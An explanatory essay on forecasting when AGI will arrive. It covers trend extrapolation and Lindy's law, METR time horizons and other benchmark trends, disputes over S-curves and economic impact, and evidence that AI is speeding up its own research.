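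In 1965 it was easier to make the opposite mistake and expect the speed record for aeroplanes that take off by themselves to keep rising at the same rate. At 129 mph a year, the record would have reached about 3,500 mph by 1976 and would be about 10,000 mph now. Instead it rose by 123 mph in those 11 years and has not risen since. Higher speeds were physically possible, as the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, showed when it flew at 4,519 mph in 1967. But nobody wanted a faster aeroplane that could take off by itself badly enough to pay for one. Interest in going beyond the Moon had faded for similar reasons.

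Heninger lists other possible causes of a plateau, including a basic design that has reached its best form, research that moves elsewhere during a war, new regulations and changes in prices. Cheap fuel, for example, gives tractor makers less reason to improve fuel efficiency. Most of these causes don't show up in the curve, so a forecaster has to look for them separately.

### As long again

People who notice that every trend must end often predict the end too soon. Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives several examples. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens.) The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to slow, and in early 2026 a team made a similar forecast about AI test results. The essay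 doesn't include examples of the opposite error, such as extrapolating the trend in the airspeed record past 1965.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand its causes. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last generation of aircraft, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next. When nobody understands a trend, he recommends defaulting to Lindy's law and expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

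The formula follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Suppose the trend has lasted seven years. It will end within another two only if its whole life is less than nine years, in which case more than 7/9 of it has already passed. The chance of that is

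1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

This is Alexander's figure for AI, counting from 2019 as the start of rapid progress through larger models. In general, if a trend has lasted *a* years,

**chance of lasting at least n more years = a / (a + n)**

When *n* equals *a*, the chance is one half, which gives the rule its name of "as long again".

The answer depends on the starting date. Counting from the revival of neural networks around 2010 gives only an 11 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years. The answer also depends on what "about as long" means. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the median and average remaining life can't both always equal the age. Alexander describes his rule in terms of the average, but his 22 per cent comes from the median version, in which a few trends last so long that the average remaining life is infinite. If the average had to equal the age, the chance of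 surviving two more years would be (7/9)², or 60 per cent, leaving a 40 per cent chance that the trend ends.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had used the same argument to predict how long Broadway plays, governments and the human species would last. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves objects to the derivation. He replies that the argument works only before you know how old something is. Once you know its age, the forecast depends on how long you already thought such things tend to last. We know enough about human lifespans, for example, not to give an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160. Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only when nothing suggests a natural time scale.

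Ord gives a better reason for the rule. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but we don't know whether that chance is high or low. If the trend survives for a long time, the chance is probably low, so we should expect it to last longer than we first thought, even though the chance itself hasn't changed. This effect fades if the yearly chance can't be close to zero, and disappears if the chance rises exponentially with the trend's age.

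That matters for AI because some of its progress comes from spending that has grown much faster than the world economy and can't do so forever. A forecaster who can estimate when the money will run short has a time scale, and should use it instead of the rule. Even where the rule applies, it is very vague, giving a seven-year-old trend a 95 per cent chance of lasting between about two more months and 273 more years.

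### Spaceflight in 1969 and AI in 1965

The rule would have had mixed results if people had used it on the two technologies of the 1960s:

| Trend | Date of forecast | Age | Even chance of ending by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People travelling further into space, from Gagarin's flight | 1969 | 8 years | 1977 | Stopped in 1970 |
| The same, counting from Sputnik | 1969 | 12 years | 1981 | Stopped in 1970 |
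| Progress in AI programs, from the Logic Theorist | 1965 | 9 years | 1974 | Slowed within about ten years |
| Falling cost of computing, from ENIAC | 1965 | 20 years | 1985 | Still falling in the 2020s |

The crew of Apollo 13 set a record for distance from the Earth in April 1970 that still stood 53 years later, according to AI Impacts. Under the rule, the trend had only an 8 to 11 per cent chance of ending within a year of the first Moon landing. One such failure doesn't refute the rule, because events with a 10 per cent chance do happen. But NASA was already scaling back the Moon programme before the landing. Anyone who knew this had good reason to expect an early end without using the rule, which is meant for trends that nobody understands.

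The result also depends on what counts as the trend. Gott applied the rule to human spaceflight in 1993, when it was 32 years old, which gave it an even chance of ending by 2025. People still fly in space in 2026, although they stopped going further into space.

It is hard to say when the AI trend ended, or whether it was a single trend. The median of 1974 fits well with Lighthill's report in 1973 and the fall in British funding soon after, but chess programs kept improving throughout the 1970s. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries that led to today's language models, with none between 1967 and 2010. By that list, progress stopped two years after the forecast, and the rule would have given an 18 per cent chance of it stopping that soon. But the list is rather selective and leaves out the work of the 1980s that made it practical to train networks with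 several layers.

The rule would have been most useful as a check on the optimists. When Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years, AI programs had been improving for about four. The chance that this progress would last another twenty years was

4 / (4 + 20) ≈ 17%

Nobody knew whether twenty more years at the same pace would be enough to reach AGI, and the rule gave less than a one-in-five chance that the pace would last that long. The same arithmetic would have been too pessimistic about hardware. In 1960 the cost of computing had been falling quickly for 15 years, and it had to keep doing so for another 62 before $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match Moravec's estimate for the brain. The rule gave a 19 per cent chance that the trend would last that long, and it more or less did.

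The rule also doesn't predict what happens after a trend ends. Most of Heninger's plateaus were temporary, which would have given a forecaster in 1975 reason to doubt that AI had stalled for good. If the plateau in AI began around 1970 and lasted 21 years, his average, progress would have resumed in about 1991. That is close to when, by Moravec's account, AI programs began to get much faster computers and improve again. The match is mostly luck, since Heninger's plateaus lasted anywhere from five years to more than fifty.

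## Whether today's capability measures show how far is left

In 1960 nobody could plot the progress of AI as a whole, because no scale covered both proving theorems and playing checkers. Simon and Minsky had to judge the field's pace by impression. Forecasters now have years of test scores from hundreds of AI systems, so they can extrapolate what the systems do as well as the computing power that goes into them. If some score corresponded to AGI, the trend would give a date without any assumptions about brains.

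The best-known of these trends comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

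Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, wanted a scale that could cover both the feeble language models of 2019 and those of 2025. They chose to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation works it out:

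1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
3. An AI agent, which is a language model with tools such as the ability to run code, attempts each task six times.
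4. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time people needed:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. If *β* is 1, a system with a four-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

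A four-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not, as people often assume, how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A system with a four-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every four-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

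Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks to measure how long a task the best AI systems could complete half the time, judged by how long it takes a person. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

### One scale from many tests

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. While every system scores close to zero, or once every system scores close to 100 per cent, the scores can't show which is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many tests into one scale, which Epoch AI publishes in a rescaled form as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

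**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))**

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores.

The method can compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose *a* is 1 for two tests. An old system scores 50 per cent on the easy one, and a newer system scores 95 per cent on the easy one and 50 per cent on the hard one. By the formula, the newer system is 2.9 units ahead of the old one, so the hard test is 2.9 units harder than the easy test. If a third system scores 95 per cent on the hard test, it is 5.9 units ahead of the old system, even though the old system never took the hard test.

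Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 tests. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best systems had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. The scale agrees fairly well with METR's, since a system's capability score predicts most of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. This is some evidence that both scales measure a real and general improvement, although both rely heavily on programming and other problems with checkable answers.

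### How the forecasts turned out

The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. If it had gone on doubling every seven months, then by November 2026, twenty months later, it would have been

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026 on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months later. But Kwa and colleagues had also noticed that horizons might have been doubling every four months since 2024. That rate gives a forecast of 32 hours for November 2026, which is much closer to the reported figure.

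The doubling time has fallen steadily. The first three figures here come from Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last is METR's:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days |
| 2024 | about 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days |

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than a quarter of that.

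Ajeya Cotra, who made the forecast based on brain anchors, predicted in early 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median), with a 60 per cent chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR's November estimate of 27 hours, which comes from a different set of tasks, is close to her original median.

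The joined-up scale did about as well. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, and the resulting forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that month as the hardest test for the method because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

On their scale, progress seems to have nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That finding is less certain than it looks, because when they ran the same check on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around when reasoning models appeared, but warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Companies can train a model by trial and error on mathematics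 problems because a computer can mark the answers, but this is much harder for tasks like choosing a research topic.

These forecasts were wrong by months or about a year, while Simon's chess forecast was wrong by thirty years. But they looked only one or two years ahead and predicted scores, whereas Simon predicted achievements.

### The curve that was meant to flatten

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the strongest challenge to the exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading systems from METR's data, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, and a curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at that point. The best time horizons in mid-2025 were about an hour and a half, so the fit implied a ceiling of around three hours.

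The early-2026 forecast that Scott Alexander criticised in his Astral Codex Ten essay was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. METR had published a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 the previous December. The next system released scored far above the forecast's curve.

Ge and colleagues also had a second and more interesting model. They treated the time horizon as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

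horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning)

They estimate that base ability, which comes mainly from training larger networks on more data, passed its inflection point in November 2024, and that reasoning will reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. They proved that when several S-curves are multiplied, and each takes off as the one before it flattens, their product can look like steady exponential growth until the last one flattens. On this view, the trend continues only as long as researchers keep making breakthroughs, much as the airspeed record rose only as long as engineers kept finding new engines.

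This model gave nearly the same forecast as METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The seven-month trend would have put the horizon at about five hours by then. A technology at its inflection point can at most double, so the model's ceiling was roughly ten hours. METR's November figure was nearly three times that. Ge and colleagues had said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast, only showing that the data could support another reading. Their argument about breakthroughs may still be right, because there may have been another breakthrough.

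METR has a good reason for not fitting S-curves. Long before its inflection point, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. If you double the ceiling and move the inflection point one doubling time later, the early part of the curve hardly changes. However carefully the curve is fitted, a small measurement error can therefore change the estimated ceiling enormously. For the same reason, a good exponential fit doesn't show that a ceiling is far off.

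### How accurate the horizons are

METR has few long tasks and has timed people on even fewer. In January 2026, it enlarged its set to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the plausible range for the time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and it needed longer ones for its November update.

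In a note on its own assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in the human times might cut the best systems' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent cut. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

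This is reassuring for predicting when general AI will arrive, because a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by only about four months when horizons double every 3.6 months. The one bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem with METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 systems, difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to go from day-long tasks to month-long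 ones.

### What score would mean AGI

METR supplies good estimates of the present level and the doubling time, but forecasters still have to guess the requirement. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours), a working year (2,000 hours) and a forty-year career (80,000 hours):

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
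|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One year | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| One career | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

The required time horizon varies almost 500-fold in this table, yet all the dates fall within about six years. Forecasters in 1960 had no range of dates this narrow. If AGI means a long enough time horizon on tasks like METR's, and growth continues, the length required doesn't change the arrival date very much.

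But METR's tasks are mostly about software, and AGI would have to do much more. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for some kind of work is a thousand times shorter than for software, reaching today's software level would take ten doublings, or three years at the fastest rate in the table. If progress in that work is also slower, the wait could be much longer, and the software trend wouldn't show it.

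The Epoch Capabilities Index also doesn't show how far is left, because its scale has no top and no score on it represents a human. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in multiples of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but admit that few people could say what a system two such jumps ahead would be able to do.

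*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, computing-based models and trend extrapolation. It was published by RAND, which also ran the 1964 survey about Moon bases and machines with high IQs. All four methods had moved towards earlier dates, but none has a track record on AGI, since no forecast of AGI has yet come true. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release, and some of their answers leak into the data that companies train on.

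They also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive. Differing definitions explain part of this. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap partly to the time companies would need to adopt the machines. But both questions, like those in the earlier surveys, were about feasibility, not adoption. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording. If a small change in the question can move experts' answers by decades, an average of those answers is a poor substitute for a known requirement.

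As a practical alternative, Sarma and colleagues propose that governments name results that would make them reconsider. One such result would be an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, which could happen in 2027 according to the table above.

### Work that no computer can mark

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours with no background knowledge. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result.

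The November 2026 update added some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that the systems were improving on hard-to-score work as well, but they had no measure of it as clear as the time horizon.

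Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six leading systems on tasks from Epoch's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index. A record score on 38 or more tests did not mean a system could do the job of the people who compile them.

In 2026 OpenAI and Google released data on how their own staff use AI. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared this data with an extrapolation that converts Epoch's index into METR-style horizons. For 1 September 2026 the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. The horizons from real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. Naam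 adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own figure in November was up to 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, and with *β* at 1 it would be a quarter as long, or about seven hours, which is still some 34 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's critics also objected that some of the tasks people try at work are impossible. If more than a fifth are, no system can reach 80 per cent.

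How fast AI improves on real work matters more here than how far behind it is now. If AI were 34 times behind on real work but improving just as fast, it would be only about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. If Naam is right that AI also improves more slowly on real work, the lag grows every month, and dates based on METR's chart are too early by an unknown amount. Forecasters most need a measurement of that rate, and five months of data from one company can't settle it.

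### How fast a low score can rise

Sceptics often point to tests on which AI still does badly. The record of the last two years suggests caution about that too.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure how well AI agents do ordinary paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours. An AI agent got the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Pairs of judges agreed more than 94 per cent of the time.

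In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably concluded at the time that AI was far from able to do most remote work. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent in the same comparison.

In the original study, Mazeika and colleagues also asked judges which of two agents had come closer to finishing each project, and newer agents did steadily better. The success rate stayed near zero because almost-finished projects counted as failures. A score like that can stay flat for years while systems improve, then rise quickly, so a low score isn't evidence of a long wait.

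The rise also doesn't show how soon AI will manage the rest. Between those two dates the score doubled about every three months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 100 per cent by March 2027. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 90 per cent in September 2027 and never reaches 100. The remaining projects may also be the hard ones, as Bar-Hillel warned about translation. Even a perfect score would not amount to AGI, because the index leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and anything whose success takes time to judge.

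ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests begun by the AI researcher François Chollet, consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI systems scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's systems.

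| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | 8 months |

Dreyfus's 1965 criticism of machine translation stayed true for decades, but a similar criticism based on AI results on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 would have been true for only a few months.

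Chollet argues that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a sensible way to recognise AGI, and it explains why his tests keep getting replaced, but it doesn't measure how far away AGI is. People may run out of such tasks after the next test or after twenty more, and we can't tell which from scores on the current one.

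### Capability and economic effect

Some researchers think test scores are the wrong thing to extrapolate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, like electricity or the internet, however fast its scores rise. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products, people deciding to use those products, and organisations slowly changing to benefit from them. Each stage moves at its own speed, and benchmarks track only the early part of this process.

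Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for a large motor gained little. The big gains came some forty years after electric power became available, once owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around many small motors. As a similar case, they cite a survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

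They also doubt that scores measure usefulness. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a system that passes the exam may be of little help to them. A widely used program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. When mistakes are dangerous, people have good reason to wait for evidence that only real use can provide, and gathering it takes time.

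In their reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project pointed out that people had taken up chatbots far faster than earlier technologies, and that many doctors and lawyers were using them at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't help to redesign the factory, a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself, for example by learning a company's procedures as a new employee does. AI companies can also use their own systems for AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them.

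The projects in the Remote Labor Index are real commissions, so the jump to 41.3 per cent weakens the claim that high scores don't translate into work a customer would buy, at least for work done entirely on a computer. The index doesn't show how quickly customers will hire AI agents. That depends on prices, trust, law and habit, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about all of those even if AI could complete every project in the index.

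For predicting when AGI will arrive, their argument matters mostly because it implies that a small economic effect is weak evidence that AGI is far off. Like the Wright Flyer, the first AGI could exist for years before it showed up in economic statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AGI is Not a Milestone* (2025), arguing that no level of capability will set off sudden economic change and that people should stop treating AGI as a finishing line.

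In November 2025, members of both camps published a list of points they agreed on. They expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, but thought the systems might keep failing at everyday tasks that people find easy.

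## Whether AI's help with research changes the speed

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that its causes will keep working as before. A faster aeroplane did little to help engineers design the next one, but AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. If better systems speed up the research that produces still better systems, progress could accelerate in a way nobody could predict from the earlier trend.

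### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's 1965 essay, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", makes the classic argument that AI could speed up AI research. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at all intellectual work, including designing machines, and the machines it designed could design even better ones. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

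By his definition, the explosion starts only after machines have passed AGI, so we can't use the argument to predict when AGI will arrive. People who expect feedback to bring AGI sooner need to show that systems short of AGI already speed up research considerably.

The main counterargument is that ideas get harder to find. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Engineers have also used computers to design chips for decades, so better computers have long given them some help in building better ones. Yet the cost of computing fell at about the same average rate in the forty years after 1965 as in the twenty years before. A defender of Good's argument could answer that people still did most of the thinking.

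Chips and experiments also limit the pace. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for training runs to finish, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. A good enough AI might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but it would still have to run some.

These effects fit into one formula:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × (growth in work needed / growth in research speed)**

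Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities takes 50 per cent more work than the one before. If better AI also makes research 67 per cent faster, the next doubling takes 1.5 / 1.67 = 0.9 times as long. If it makes research only 36 per cent faster, the next doubling takes 1.1 times as long. Both sides can therefore agree that AI helps with research and that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about which effect is larger.

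### Doublings that get shorter or longer

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the total time for all of them is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

An infinite number of doublings would fit into 40 months. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Nothing physical can double forever, and the paper notes that practical obstacles usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent more time than the last, growth continues but keeps slowing.

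The table shows how many times its starting level the quantity would reach:

| Time since the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 415 | 64 | 31 |
| 3 years | 3.8 million | 512 | 106 |

After one year, the fastest curve is only about 1.6 times as high as the slowest. METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a year of such data could not distinguish the three curves. Two years later, the fastest curve is more than 7,000 times as high as the middle one.

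The doubling time for those horizons fell from about 210 days to 110. This may not favour the first column, because a single speed-up, such as the one that came with reasoning models, would also lower the average doubling time if forecasters measured it over more recent periods.

Whether doublings get shorter or longer matters less when the goal is near. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a forty-year career takes about 11.5 doublings. If each takes 3.6 months, AI reaches that goal in spring 2030. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, AI reaches it around the end of 2028. If each is 10 per cent longer instead, AI reaches it in late 2032. If AGI needed thirty doublings, it would take about fifty years if doublings got longer at that rate, and less than three if they got shorter.

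### What it means for Claude to lead research

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to track the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means the AI did most of the task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on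 more than 90 per cent.

That is a large change in six months, but it measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If the 26 per cent were also a share of the researchers' time, and Claude cut that time to nothing, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast, not counting any help Claude gave with the rest. The true gain could be smaller, because AI makes minor experiments easier to run and researchers may run many more of them. AI's share of tasks would then rise even if the most important work went no faster. Claude also graded its own contribution, and outsiders have no independent grades to compare.

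Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's research *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Progress may not double, though, because researchers who are twice as productive don't have twice as many chips.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

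Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run without people.

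A burst of releases is weak evidence of faster research, because a company chooses when to release its models and can make several versions from the same work. The two accounts may still both be true if AI's help only makes up for research getting harder. In that case, AI's help could be a major factor in recent gains while the index keeps rising at its old rate, and progress would have slowed without it.

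The effect of money on AI progress is difficult to separate from the effect of AI's help with research, partly because companies spend the money in the hope that AI will speed up its own development. In August Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement the central reason for the industry's spending, as Bao Yilong reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管*. He called that spending a larger scientific bet than Apollo. He compared today's AI-assisted research to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines, but said AI was still far from redesigning itself. If investors pay for more chips because they expect an intelligence explosion, progress may accelerate even if AI contributes little to the research.

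Ordinary growth in resources is already very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, which together increase the available computing about 3.75-fold a year. Better algorithms also roughly triple the effect of a given amount of computing each year, and they were improving at about that rate well before AI systems could do much research.

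### OpenAI's falling loss

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

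**loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)**

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress and published figures for the company's own models. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the right token.

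In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. He also thought a rapid series of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

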